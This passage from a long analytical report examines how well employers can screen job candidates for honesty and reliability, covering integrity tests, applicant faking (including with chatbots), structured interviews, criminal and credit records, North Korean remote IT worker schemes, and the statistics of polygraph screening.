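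Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012) presented the industry's view in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*. They listed coding errors in the meta-analysis and objected that it excluded laboratory studies, comparisons between criminals and other people, and studies of whole stores before and after a test was introduced. They also noted that employers normally combine an integrity test with other methods.

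Van Iddekinge and colleagues replied to their critics in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). Only about 30% of the studies they could obtain from the older meta-analysis had met their criteria for inclusion. Some types of study they had excluded gave suspiciously high figures, with corrected validities of up to .80 when the outcome was a polygraph result. They maintained that the disputed decisions had little or no effect on the results.

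The corrections that drove the dispute over ability tests matter less here than the difference between the two teams' raw correlations. Ones and colleagues put the reliability of supervisors' ratings at .52 and the spread of employees' scores at 0.81 of the applicants'. With those averages, an observed correlation of just under .25 rises to .34 after correction for noisy ratings and to .41 after correction for range restriction. Even without the correction for range restriction, their figure would be more than twice the .15 of Van Iddekinge and colleagues, whose observed correlation was .12.

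Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, tried to find out why. They compared the two analyses on the studies most like real hiring, in which applicants took the test and researchers later measured the outcome without relying on self-reports. They judged the rules for excluding studies, the corrections and chance all to be unlikely explanations. They could go no further because neither team had published a full list of the correlations it used. The dispute therefore depends on studies that outsiders can't inspect, many of them owned by companies that sell the tests. This is a good reason to give the publishers' figure of .27 less weight than the .12 from other researchers, even though nobody has proved bias.

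### Asking the same person twice

The gap between .42 and .15 has a simpler explanation than the gap between the two teams. When researchers rely on self-reports, the same person fills in both the integrity test and the report of misconduct, and candid people look worse on both than liars do. Overt tests add to the problem because they often ask directly about past theft, and the second form then asks nearly the same question.

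If candour correlates c with each form and the forms have nothing else in common, the two sets of answers will correlate c². At c = .5 that is .25, even if the test doesn't help at all to predict what people do. If the real relation with conduct contributes .15, candour has to add .27 to reach .42, which requires a c of about .52. Nobody has measured c, but a value of that size isn't far-fetched.

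But .15 is probably too low, because even a test that predicted theft perfectly would correlate weakly with records that miss most thefts. The true figure for misconduct in general probably lies between .15 and .42, and no existing study shows where. For secret and deliberate theft, which the aircraft-parts company fears, it could lie outside that range.

Research on drug use suggests that the setting in which people take an integrity test matters. Schmidt and colleagues pooled studies that compared integrity scores with people's own admissions of drug and alcohol abuse. Among students and employees, the average correlations ranged from .34 to .51. Among job applicants, the correlation for drug abuse was .21. Applicants have a reason to hide drug use both on the test and when asked about it directly, but they seem not to have hidden it consistently enough to keep the correlation as high.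 Schmidt and colleagues estimated that the correlation in practice is probably about .30, but they had found no study that tested applicants and followed them over time.

### The same average as ability tests

When Sackett and colleagues revised the ranking of hiring methods, correcting the older estimates more cautiously for range restriction, they gave integrity tests a mean validity of .31, the same as ability tests. Taken at face value, this suggests that skill is not much easier to test than honesty.

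Both figures describe overall job performance, which usually means a supervisor's rating. The .31 comes from relating answers on honesty questionnaires to judgments of how well people did their jobs. It lies between the results of the two meta-analyses, closer to the .41 of Ones and colleagues than to the .15 of Van Iddekinge and colleagues, so their disagreement applies to it too.

An integrity test can predict good work without detecting lies. Schmidt and colleagues describe research by Ones, based on 1,365 people and a pool of earlier studies, which found that different integrity tests largely measure the same thing. This common factor correlates most with conscientiousness, the tendency to be careful and dependable, followed by emotional stability and agreeableness. The .31 correlation may reflect little more than the good ratings that careful, calm and pleasant employees get. Someone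 could have all three qualities and be a spy, or be honest but forgetful and quarrelsome.

Ability tests and integrity tests both correlate .31 with job ratings. People taking an ability test have to reason, so its correlation measures how much reasoning matters for those ratings. An integrity test collects only indirect signs of honesty, so its correlation could reflect honesty, tidiness or skill at guessing what employers like.

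Validity also varies more across settings for integrity tests (standard deviation .20) than for ability tests (.14). In one setting in ten, the validity of an integrity test should fall below .05, which is close to zero, while that of an ability test should fall below .13. An employer is therefore less sure how well an integrity test will work. A clear benefit of integrity tests is that the average difference between Black and White test-takers is only 0.10 standard deviations, against 0.79 on ability tests. If half of White applicants pass an integrity test, so do about 46% of Black applicants.

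### What applicants do when a job is at stake

People often fake their answers on tests to look better than they are. Hogrefe, a test publisher, cites research by Griffith and Converse (2011) estimating that 30 to 50% of applicants have misrepresented themselves at some point in a hiring process. Birkeland and colleagues pooled 33 studies in 2006 and found that applicants scored nearly half a standard deviation higher than other people on conscientiousness and emotional stability, which integrity tests also draw on.

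Exaggeration affects who gets hired when some applicants exaggerate more than others. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the average score would rise, but the ranking would stay the same and the employer would hire the same people. Someone who exaggerates by half a standard deviation, however, will overtake honest rivals who were slightly better. Such people are therefore overrepresented at the top of the ranking, as cheats are on an ability test.

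Validity falls when the stakes are high. Researchers pooled studies of personality tests in general and compared tests taken when little was at stake with tests taken for a job or something similar. Across all the studies, validity was .17 when stakes were low and .13 when they were high. Where the researchers could match the two kinds of study more closely, it was .27 and .12. By the conversion formula, the better half of scorers in the matched studies have a 59% chance of a better-than-average outcome when stakes are low and a 54% chance when they are high. Dunlop, Xia and Anglim (2025), in *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, reviewed the recent research and reached the milder conclusion that validity declines but the tests still have some useful predictive power.

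These results matter for integrity tests because many validation studies use current employees, who have less to gain from a good score than applicants do. Harris and colleagues complain that their opponents gave an incomplete account of how well integrity tests resist faking. But thieves who apply for jobs, the people the employer is trying to identify, have more reason than most people to fake a test about theft.

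Test designers have tried several ways to reduce faking. The simplest is to warn applicants that the employer can detect deception or that deception has consequences. ITB Academic Tests' *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (2026) cites a finding by Moon and colleagues (2025) that warnings reduce faking by 0.31 standard deviations, a small to moderate effect. But warnings can make honest, self-critical applicants anxious, and a warning that the employer will catch every faker is untrue. Designers can instead reword items so that neither answer sounds shameful. If they go too far, the test no longer distinguishes between people at the extremes, where an employer most needs it to.

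A more ambitious remedy is the forced-choice format. A conventional test asks the candidate how far she agrees with statements such as "I meet my deadlines", so she can agree with every flattering one. A forced-choice test pairs that statement with another flattering one, such as "I keep my temper", and asks which describes her better, so she cannot claim both. The drawback is that choosing one quality means giving up points for another. With simple scoring, the result therefore shows which of her qualities are strongest, but not whether she has more of them than other candidates do. More elaborate statistical models partly recover that comparison. Dunlop and colleagues conclude that many methods for preventing faking, including forced choice, involve practical or statistical trade-offs.

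### When a chatbot fills in the form

Faking used to depend on the applicant's own sense of what an employer wants, but applicants can now ask a language model. Phillips and Robie's *Can a computer outfake a human?* (2023) compared GPT-3.5, Jasper, Google Bard and GPT-4 with students who had been asked to give ideal answers. GPT-4 did best, both on a test with rating scales and on a forced-choice test, a format that was supposed to make faking hard. Newer models are much more capable than those four, so the result probably understates how well an applicant can now fake answers with free tools.

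Deeper Signals, a company that sells personality assessments, gives a more hopeful account of this research. It reports that ChatGPT produced more favourable profiles than students did, but that forced-choice tests built from short phrases were clearly harder to manipulate than tests with single statements. Both results could be true, since a format can reduce the advantage without removing it. However, the company benefits from a hopeful answer, and the models keep improving.

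Some tests include checks for faking, such as items that hardly anyone could honestly endorse. In *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*, Robie and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on whether a chatbot can score well without being detected. Hogrefe cites that work for its warning that methods that catch human fakers may not work as expected on answers that a model wrote or helped to write.

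Far fewer people may cheat with generative AI than could. In the third quarter of 2024, researchers asked 5,675 job applicants whether they had used it on a standard pre-hire assessment of ability and personality. Fewer than 3% reported using generative AI alone, though up to 19% reported using it together with other tools such as search engines. The true figures were probably higher because applicants were reporting on their own behavior, and the survey is now two years old.

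The company can stop candidates from using a chatbot by supervising the questionnaire, as it would an ability test. But a candidate can still judge for herself which answers the company wants, and a dishonest one is likely to know.

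## Interviews, references and records

The aircraft-parts company now has a shortlist from its tests and questionnaires. Like most employers, it then has a manager interview the candidates, telephones their former employers, and uses a screening firm to look up criminal records and perhaps credit reports.

Many managers hold what psychologists call unstructured interviews, conversations in which they ask whatever the CV brings to mind and form an impression. Sackett and colleagues estimated the validity of these interviews at .19, half the .38 that Schmidt and Hunter reported in 1998, and expected them to be no better than chance in one setting in ten. In a structured interview, every candidate answers the same questions and the interviewers score the answers on a written scale. This method ranked first in Sackett and colleagues' comparison, at .42. By the earlier conversion formula, a candidate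 who scores in the top half in a structured interview has a 64% chance of performing better than most, against 56% in an unstructured one.

### How to build a structured interview

The company starts by asking its current administrators what they do all day and where people have gone wrong. It turns their answers into perhaps eight questions. Some are about the past ("Tell me about a time when a backup failed") and others pose a problem ("A director wants a colleague's password this afternoon. What do you do?"). Before meeting any candidate, the company also writes descriptions of weak, average and strong answers, which psychologists call anchors. For the backup question, they might look like this.

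| Score | What the answer contains |
|---|---|
| 1 | A vague account that blames colleagues and leaves out how the data came back |
| 3 | A clear account of the repair, but no change in practice afterwards |
| 5 | A clear account of the repair, prompt warning to the people affected, and monthly test restores from then on |

Several interviewers score each answer separately and compare notes only afterwards. If two interviewers' scores for the same candidates correlate at .50, half the variance in one interviewer's scores reflects something both noticed, and the other half is that interviewer's own error. Averaging three interviewers' scores cuts the error variance to a third, so the shared part rises to .50/(.50 + .50/3), or 75% of the total. Validity is proportional to the square root of the shared part, so a validity of .30 for one interviewer becomes .30 × √(.75/.50), or .37, for three.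 The gain shrinks if the interviewers talk before scoring, because they then pick up one another's errors.

Sackett and colleagues think structured interviews, like job knowledge tests and work samples, do well because employers design them around a particular job. Asking a candidate how she handled a failed backup gives a sample of how she has worked, though a less direct one than watching her repair a database. Structured interviews also ranked first because the revision lowered their validity estimate less than those for ability tests and work samples.

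Structured interviews have only slightly higher average validity than job knowledge tests, and their validity varies much more from place to place. In one setting in ten, the validity of structured interviews should fall below .18, and that of job knowledge tests below .23. An employer that mainly wants to avoid a poor method could reasonably prefer the knowledge test.

### Competence, charm and honesty

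Like the figures for ability and integrity tests, the .42 is based mostly on supervisors' ratings, so it is not evidence that interviews predict theft or leaking. Part of it may come from charm, which can raise both the interview score and the later rating. Adding interviewers does not remove this effect if they all like the same people.

The company could add a question about trust, such as "Tell me about a time when you could see data that you had no reason to see." The strongest answer would be that the candidate reported the access and asked somebody to remove it. As with an integrity test, a dishonest candidate who knows the job could give the same answer, and the interviewers would have to give her a 5. The question mostly shows whether the candidate knows what a good administrator does. This is useful because some leaks come from ignorance, but it is closer to competence than to honesty.

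Many interviewers believe they can make up for this by watching the candidate closely. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 documents on how well people tell lies from truth without equipment or training. In these experiments, 24,483 people judged true and false statements made by 4,435 others. The judges were right 54% of the time, when guessing would ordinarily have given 50%, and they recognised 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

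People therefore do better than chance. Bond and DePaulo point out that the effect is a little larger than the typical finding in social psychology. It is still far too small to be useful in hiring. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 candidates lie about something important and that interviewers judge them as accurately as the people in these experiments did. The interviewers would catch about 24 of the liars and wrongly suspect about 370 honest candidates, so 94% of the people they suspected would be honest.

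Honesty may be harder to judge in a job interview than in the average lie-detection experiment. Bond and DePaulo found that people look more deceptive when they badly want to be believed. They suggest that observers expect a liar to be anxious and tormented, so an honest speaker who worries about her credibility, such as a nervous candidate who needs the job, can match the stereotype.

Science News' *Lie defectives* describes a later analysis of individual judges by Bond and DePaulo, in which experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones at detecting lies. The best scored about 75%, no higher than the best score that guessing would have produced among so many people. On a test of 16 statements, about 38 of every 1,000 people would get at least 12 (75%) right by guessing.

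Levine (2018) notes that people everywhere believe liars avoid eye contact, and that anyone can buy training in reading such signs. Psychologists who examined 158 possible signs of lying found that most were unrelated to it and the rest only weakly related. In *Why do lie-catchers fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) asked whether people are poor at detecting lies because they look for the wrong signs or because the right signs are faint. They concluded that faint signs were the main problem, which would explain why practice helps so little.

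Hartwig and Bond also found that impressions of incompetence correlate .59 with judgments that somebody is lying. An interviewer may therefore mark an inarticulate candidate down twice, once for seeming incompetent and again for seeming dishonest, and rate a fluent, well-prepared liar too highly on both.

These experiments mostly involve strangers and brief encounters, and Bond and DePaulo left out studies in which judges knew the speaker or had systematic aids. Employers, unlike most of the judges, can check the facts. If a candidate says that she moved a hospital's databases to new servers in 2023, the interviewer can ask who ran the project and call that person.

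### References and job history

A reference is weak evidence of character because the candidate usually chooses who gives it. Former employers may also fear a lawsuit if they criticise her, and some confirm only her job title and dates. Others might praise an employee they are glad to lose. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of reference checks at .26 in 1998, and the revised ranking has no figure for them. References are more useful for checking facts, provided the company finds the referee's telephone number itself, since a number on the CV could belong to a friend.

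Most employers also look at how long a candidate has done similar work, but years of experience predict performance poorly. Their revised validity is .07, which gives someone with more experience than most a 52% chance of performing better than most. Detailed life-history forms, which collect what psychologists call biodata, predict performance much better. The employer asks its current staff many questions about their past, finds out which answers go with good performance in that job, and scores applicants on those. This method has a validity of .38, which varies little between settings.

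A person's past can therefore predict their future, but how well depends on which part of the past the employer looks at and what it is trying to predict. Biodata forms predict job performance well because researchers picked the questions that predicted it. An employer that refuses anyone with a criminal conviction usually has no such evidence for its rule.

### Criminal records

Granik and Kulow (2026), in *Criminal Justice and Employment Discrimination*, estimate that one in three American adults, nearly 80 million people, has a criminal record that may appear on a routine check. Some of these records contain errors. Lageson, who studied criminal records in New Jersey, lists incorrect Social Security numbers and inaccurate names among the common ones. A record can also include an arrest that never led to a conviction.

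An old criminal record is much less informative than a new one, because the risk of reoffending falls steadily with time and, after enough years without an arrest, is almost the same as for the general population. In 2012 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces American law against discrimination at work, advised employers not to ban everyone with a record but to consider how long ago the offence was, whether the person has changed since, and whether the crime is relevant to the job. A conviction for selling stolen trade secrets, for example, matters more for a database administrator than one for drunk driving.

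Employers rarely learn how the people they reject would have behaved. The US military is a partial exception because it sometimes admits recruits with serious records. In a 2016 draft of *Does a Criminal Past Predict Worker Performance?*, Lundquist, Pager and Strader used data from a freedom-of-information request to follow 1,275,281 people who enlisted between 2002 and 2009. Of these, 4,862 had a felony waiver, which is special permission to enlist despite an arrest or conviction for an offence that carries a year or more in prison. Ninety percent of the waivers were in the Army.

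In the raw figures, 35% of recruits with felony waivers left before the end of their term, compared with 30% of all recruits. The gap disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences such as education, branch of service and period of enlistment. After adjustment, recruits with felony waivers had 0.96 times the odds of other recruits of leaving early, and 1.1 times the odds of leaving for misconduct or poor performance. Neither ratio was statistically distinguishable from 1.

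The version published in Social Forces was slightly less reassuring. According to UMass Amherst, where Lundquist teaches, 6.6% of recruits with felony records were discharged for a legal offence, against 5% of the others. Recruits with felony records were also 32% more likely than similar recruits to become sergeants. They were 80% more likely to die in service, apparently because more of them had combat jobs.

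A felony record did predict later offences, but only a little: 6.6% of recruits with a record were discharged for an offence, compared with 5% of those without one. If the military had replaced all 4,862 recruits who had a record with people who had none, it could have expected about 78 fewer such discharges over eight years of recruiting. It would also have turned away more than 4,500 people who were never discharged for an offence.

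These recruits were not typical of people with felony records. The military reviewed the "whole person", including the recruit's age at the time of the offence, its circumstances, references and an interview, and a senior recruiting officer had to approve each case. Ten percent of those with felony waivers had some college education, against 4% of all recruits, which suggests that reviewers looked for strengths to offset the offence. The study therefore supports looking closely at people with records, but is weaker evidence about what would happen if an employer ignored records. Soldiers also live under closer supervision than, for example, a database administrator working from home.

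Evidence from civilian firms is mixed. Weiss, of Northwestern University, and her co-authors found that workers with criminal records stayed longer and were less likely to quit, which could reflect loyalty or a lack of other options. A record was also associated with a 34% higher chance of misconduct in sales jobs, but not in customer service. How much a record matters may therefore depend on the job, and nobody seems to have done this research on people who run databases.

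### Credit reports

Some employers check credit reports because they think people who don't pay their bills may steal. In *An Empirical Investigation of Dispositional Antecedents and Performance-Related Outcomes of Credit Scores*, Bernerth, Taylor and colleagues (2012) compared employees' credit scores with their answers to a personality questionnaire and their supervisors' assessments of their conduct and performance. People with better scores tended to be more conscientious but less agreeable, and they tended to do their jobs better and help colleagues more. Credit scores had no significant relationship with misconduct such as theft.

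The Association for Psychological Science's *Credit Screenings Lead to Unfair Hiring* reports a similar result from a financial services company. Laura Koppes Bryan and Jerry Palmer examined the credit reports of 178 employees and found no link between the reports and performance ratings or misconduct citations. The article also describes research in which hiring based on credit scores put Black applicants at a disadvantage.

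Neither study rules out a modest link. A study of 178 people would miss a true correlation of .15 about half the time, and .15 is the correlation between integrity test scores and employee records. Supervisors and personnel files also miss most theft. The case against credit checks is that employers have no good evidence that the checks work, while the harm to Black applicants is fairly clear.

Debt may still matter because a person who would never steal on her own initiative might accept money from somebody else when she cannot pay her rent. North Korea has recruited Americans in this way.

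### Workers with false identities

For years North Korea has placed computer programmers and other technical staff in remote jobs at American companies. The workers live abroad, often in China, and pretend to be in the United States. The FBI estimates that the North Korean government takes 85 to 90% of what they earn. Many can do the work, so a skills test would not have stopped them.

Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman, ran part of one such operation from her house. Fortune (2025) reports that companies sent laptops to her address, believing that their new employees lived there. She kept the machines running, installed software that let the workers control them from overseas, and filled in identity forms for them, so employers saw a company computer connecting from an American home. Investigators call such a house a laptop farm. In July 2025 a judge sentenced her and ordered her to forfeit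 about $284,000 due to the North Koreans and to pay $176,850, which she had charged them.

Chapman was one of many. In June 2025 the Justice Department announced action in 16 states and the seizure of 29 financial accounts, 21 fraudulent websites and about 200 computers. The department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* (2026) describes an operation that brought in more than $5 million by using the stolen identities of at least 80 Americans to get work at more than 100 companies.

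An Ohio indictment made public in October 2026 gives more detail about how workers got through hiring. Its claims are allegations, and most of the defendants remain at large. According to VOA's *DOJ charges 14 in North Korean IT worker scheme* (2026), the organisers told an American helper to hire an actor to attend a job interview in person. One supposed employee avoided using a video camera by submitting a form signed by a "psychologist". More than 70 companies hired workers through the scheme, which ran from 2019 to about July 2025.

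The FBI issued a warning on the same day. The warning and the court cases show how the workers have dealt with each of the usual checks.

| Check | How workers got past it |
|---|---|
| Background check | They applied under a real American's identity, so the employer checked that person's past |
| Video interview | They paid a stand-in or used AI, including deepfakes (realistic fake video) |
| Interview in person | They hired an actor, according to the Ohio indictment |
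| Drug test and fingerprints | They paid an American to provide the sample or the prints |
| US address for the laptop | They sent it to a laptop farm |

The person hired may not be the one who does the work. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested as DOJ takes down laptop farms*, quotes the FBI's finding that some North Koreans now win a job and then pay freelancers, usually in Pakistan, India or Nigeria, a fraction of the salary to do it. He also reports that the North Koreans discuss where to find Americans "facing financial stress" who might host a laptop or sit an interview, and that they look for identities suited to jobs that need a security clearance.

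The US government has hired at least one North Korean remote IT worker, probably through a contractor. Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) quotes Todd Hemmen, the FBI official who disclosed the case in July 2026, as finding it "a little bit baffling" that the worker had got in. In an earlier case, a Maryland man let a North Korean in China do software work for the Federal Aviation Administration under his name. The Maryland man had obtained jobs at 13 or more companies and received a 15-month prison sentence.

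Investigators uncovered these operations largely through the computers. When they searched Chapman's house in 2023, they found devices each labelled with a company and a stolen identity. In September 2026 the FBI searched more than 40 homes in Texas and seized about 187 laptops and remote-control devices. Volz, in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* (2026), reports that the FBI had worked with CrowdStrike, a security company, to identify the network. CrowdStrike was finding about two new cases a day that month and suspects that there are many more. Laptops from different employers in one house are hard to explain innocently, but the organisers have begun spreading them over several addresses.

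The workers wanted to keep their salaries, so they worked and behaved well, which could hide the fraud for years. After losing their jobs, some threatened former managers or demanded money in return for not leaking company data.

The FBI advises employers not to rely on any one sign, and to combine identity checks with limits on access and continued monitoring. Its earlier guidance, reported by Hughes in *FBI claims North Korean workers are hacking the US companies*, advised recruiters to compare applicants' details with one another and ask casual questions about where they live. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight* (2026) warns that employers must balance these efforts against their duties on discrimination and privacy, so the aircraft-parts company cannot simply reject applicants with Korean names or foreign accents.

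The company can do better by making sure the same person goes through every step. It could ask each finalist to come to the office, show her identity documents, repair the damaged database while somebody watches, and give her fingerprints before she leaves. An actor could get through the interview but probably couldn't repair the database. On her first day, someone who met her at the test should hand her the laptop, and the company should refuse to post it to an address she sends by email. These steps would defeat most of the methods in the table, but they wouldn't stop an American from applying under her own name and later letting somebody else use her account. In November 2025 the Justice Department announced guilty pleas from five people who had helped North Korean workers, and some of the identities used in those cases belonged to the helpers themselves.

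## Polygraph screening

The polygraph appeals to security agencies because, unlike an interview or a questionnaire, it records bodily reactions that people do not normally choose. The aircraft-parts company cannot ordinarily use one because the 1988 law stops most private employers from testing applicants. If the company won work on a secret programme, though, the government could test the administrator. Cumming (2007) explained to Congress in *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* that the law allows federal agencies to test contractors whose duties involve access to Top Secret information.

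### What happens in an examination

The examiner first interviews the administrator and goes through every question with her, so that none will surprise her later. Then he puts rubber tubes around her chest and abdomen to record her breathing, metal plates on her fingers to record sweat, and a cuff on her arm to record her blood pressure and pulse. She answers yes or no while the instrument draws a line for each measurement. The lines show only how her body reacted, so the examiner has to infer whether she lied.

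The examiner compares the person's reactions to three kinds of question. Relevant questions are about what the agency wants to know. When the US Department of Energy began screening staff in 1999, its questions covered espionage, sabotage, terrorism, leaks of classified information, unauthorised foreign contacts, and deliberate damage to government information or defence systems. Irrelevant questions, such as "What is your name?", should not worry anybody. Comparison questions are about common failings that most people would rather deny. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* gives the example "Have you ever stolen anything from the workplace?"

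Comparison questions are needed because some people react strongly to every question. According to the theory, a spy will react more strongly to the question about espionage, while an innocent person, who has nothing to fear from it, will react more strongly to the comparison question about stealing. This assumes that an innocent employee worries more about a minor theft than about an accusation that could end her career, which is far from obvious.

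Examiners usually turn the lines into numbers. In one common scheme, they score each pair of reactions from −3 to +3, with a negative score when the reaction to the relevant question was stronger. As an invented example, suppose the examiner asks about leaks three times and gives these scores.

| Run | Breathing | Sweat | Blood pressure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | −2 | −1 | −3 |
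| Second | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3 |
| Third | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

Her total is −6. An agency that counts −5 or lower as a sign of deception would fail her, but one with a cutoff of −8 would not. Software can also score the charts. *Development of a Deep-Learning-Based Computerized Scoring Algorithm* describes programs such as PolyScore, from Johns Hopkins University, which developers wrote partly because an examiner's fatigue, stress and prejudices can affect the scores.

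If the person being tested shows what examiners call a "significant response", the examiner asks her to explain it. The examination is therefore an interrogation as well as a test, and many people disclose something at this point. Someone who can't explain the reaction may have to retake the test, several times if necessary. If she already holds a clearance, the agency may restrict her access in the meantime.

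### Known events and general questions

Police use the polygraph to ask about an event they know took place. "Did you take the file home yesterday?" has a clear answer that the person knows. In screening there is no known event, so the examiner has to ask something like "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" An administrator who once told her husband why she was working late may not know whether the honest answer is yes. Another employee with the same small lapse may never think of it, so the two could react quite differently.

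Screening applicants adds another difficulty, because the agency wants to know how they will behave in the future. It might ask about past drug use to predict whether someone will leak secrets. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found no explicit statement of a plausible theory connecting the two.

A different technique, the concealed information test, avoids some of these problems. Investigators who know what a burglar stole can name that item among several others and see whether the suspect reacts to it more strongly. As *Broadening the Use of the Concealed Information Test in the Field* explains, this tests memory of the crime and does not directly try to detect lying. But an agency that screens thousands of employees is usually not investigating a particular crime, so it has no such detail to ask about.

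### The 2003 review

The Department of Energy, which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, started polygraph screening after intelligence suggested that China had stolen weapons secrets from the laboratories. Congress soon ordered it to test far more people. Many of the laboratories' scientists objected that the test had little science behind it. In 2001 Congress told the department to revise the programme to take account of a review the National Research Council was carrying out.

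The council's committee found 57 studies good enough to use, all about specific incidents. Most were laboratory experiments in which some volunteers committed a staged crime and then denied it. Four of these imitated screening by asking general questions after the staged crime. Only one study, a flawed one, directly tested accuracy on real job applicants. Most of the relevant studies fell below the standard that American science agencies normally require for funding.

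The National Research Council concluded from this evidence that tests about specific incidents can tell lies from truth "at rates well above chance, though well below perfection", at least when the people tested have no training in beating the test. It judged that screening is almost certainly less accurate, because the questions are vaguer and it is harder to establish who told the truth.

The test is unlikely ever to be extremely accurate, mainly because no bodily reaction is unique to lying. Fear of being caught raises the heart rate, but so does fear of being wrongly accused. Some evidence suggests that truthful people can react as examiners expect liars to if others already believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group. The council also warned that people might defeat the test by deliberately manipulating their responses, and that spies have the strongest reasons to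 learn how.

Polygraph practitioners argue that laboratory studies underestimate accuracy, because a volunteer with nothing to lose reacts less strongly than a real suspect. The council thought the studies were more likely to overestimate it, because laboratory examiners follow the same procedure each time and test people who are more alike. Research on real cases has a different weakness. The examiner often knows the evidence against the suspect, and researchers may treat a confession he obtains as proof that his test was right.

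Federal agencies could have helped settle this, since they were already testing thousands of their staff, but they did not keep the results in a form that anyone could use to measure accuracy. They also had no consistent definition of a correct result. Sometimes they judged the test by whether it found serious violations, and sometimes by whether it prompted any admission.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

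The council illustrated what screening can achieve with a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, including 10 spies, who take a test with an accuracy index of .90. The index is the chance that a randomly chosen liar will look more deceptive on the charts than a randomly chosen truthful person, so guessing gives .50 and a perfect test gives 1. The council considered .90 higher than anyone should expect in the field.

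The council then compared these employees with 10,000 criminal suspects, half of them guilty, who take the same test. In the table below, the employee figures are the council's, and the suspect figures are calculated using the same error rates.

| Group | Test set to | Guilty who fail | Guilty who pass | Innocent who fail | Innocent who pass | Share of those who fail who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
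| Employees | Catch most spies | 8 | 2 | 1,598 | 8,392 | 0.5% |
| Employees | Flag few people | 2 | 8 | 39 | 9,951 | 5% |
| Suspects | Catch most of the guilty | 4,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 4,200 | 83% |
| Suspects | Flag few people | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20 | 4,980 | 98% |

If the agency sets the test to catch eight of the ten spies, 1,606 employees fail, and it has to investigate about 200 people for each spy it catches. If it requires a stronger reaction before failing anyone, only 41 people fail, but eight spies pass and keep their access. Failing the test proves little at either setting, because at least 95% of the employees who fail are innocent of spying. By contrast, most of the suspects who fail are guilty.

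The difference comes entirely from the base rate. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, is easiest to apply here in the form of odds:

odds of guilt after failing = odds before the test × (share of guilty who fail ÷ share of innocent who fail)

At the first setting, 80% of guilty people and 16% of innocent people fail, so failing multiplies the odds of guilt by five. For a suspect whose odds were even before the test, failing raises the probability of guilt to 83%. For an employee whose odds were 1 to 999, it raises the probability to about 1 in 200. The stricter cut-off multiplies the odds by about 51, but an employee who fails it still has only about a 1 in 20 chance of being guilty.

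A more accurate test would help less than one might expect. The next table shows how many innocent people fail for each guilty person caught when the test is set to catch half of the guilty. It uses the council's model, in which the reactions of liars and of truthful people follow bell curves with the same spread.

| Accuracy index | Half are guilty | 1 in 10 is guilty | 1 in 1,000 is guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
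| .70 | 0.46 | 4.1 | 458 |
| .80 | 0.23 | 2.1 | 234 |
| .90 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 70 |
| .99 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 1 |

Raising the polygraph's accuracy index from .70 to .90 cuts the number of innocent people who fail for each guilty person caught by a factor of six or seven. Testing a group in which half are guilty, instead of 1 in 1,000, cuts it by a factor of about 1,000. Even with an accuracy index of .99, far higher than anyone claims for the polygraph, if 1 in 1,000 employees were a spy, one loyal employee would fail for every spy caught, and half of the spies would pass.

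Nobody knows how many employees are spies, so 1 in 1,000 is only an illustration. The National Research Council thought the rate of serious threats in security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%, and noted that one major spy had been found among perhaps 100,000 agents in the FBI's history. Leaking is probably much more common than spying, particularly if it includes careless talk at home, so a test for leakers would produce fewer false positives for each leaker it caught.

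Agencies have had problems with both settings. The CIA at one point had several hundred officers whose test results it could not resolve. Some were effectively suspended for years, and a commission led by William Webster, a former FBI director, reported "a devastating effect on morale". Other agencies flagged few people. Of 8,784 counterintelligence examinations that the Defense Department reported in 2001, 3% produced a significant response or a substantive disclosure. After the arrest of Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who had spied for Moscow, the bureau tested about 700 staff, and fewer than 1% had unresolved results.

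Because so few people fail, passing is only weak evidence that someone is not a spy. In the council's example, an employee who passes the lenient version has a 1 in 1,245 chance of being a spy, compared with 1 in 1,000 before she took it. Yet the committee found a widespread belief among officials that someone who passes is "cleared". An agency that relaxes its other precautions because of this belief could end up less secure than one that never used a polygraph.

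In 2006 the Energy Department stopped routine screening and began testing people mainly for a specific reason, such as unreported dealings with a foreign power, though it kept some random testing. This cut the number of people subject to testing from an estimated 20,000 or more to between 2,000 and 2,500. The change makes statistical sense because someone who fails is more likely to be a spy if there was already reason to suspect them. If other evidence has already raised the chance that an employee is a spy to 1 in 10, failing the more sensitive version of the test raises it to 36%, and failing the lenient one raises it to 85%.

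### The case for the polygraph

Supporters can point to the misconduct people admit during examinations. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published figures from an internal Pentagon study. The Defense Department carried out 43,434 polygraph examinations in 2011, mostly for screening. Its examinations in 2010–11 led to 3,903 admissions of misconduct, ranging from undisclosed foreign contacts to serious crimes. The study found that the department would not otherwise have learned of most of this misconduct.

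These admissions are a real benefit, and a background check might well have missed many of them. But they come only from people who can be induced to confess, and a trained spy is the least likely to be among them. A large number of admissions about minor matters is therefore weak evidence of how many spies got through. There is also no comparison group, so nobody can tell how many of these people would have disclosed the same things to a skilled interviewer without a machine.

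Deterrence is harder to measure. A potential spy may decide not to apply for a job, or a clerk may decide not to copy a file, because they expect a polygraph test. In a 2006 report, the National Science Foundation and the White House science office accepted that the polygraph has value as a deterrent. The National Research Council also thought it probably deters people, but was struck by how little research there was on what produces or weakens deterrence.

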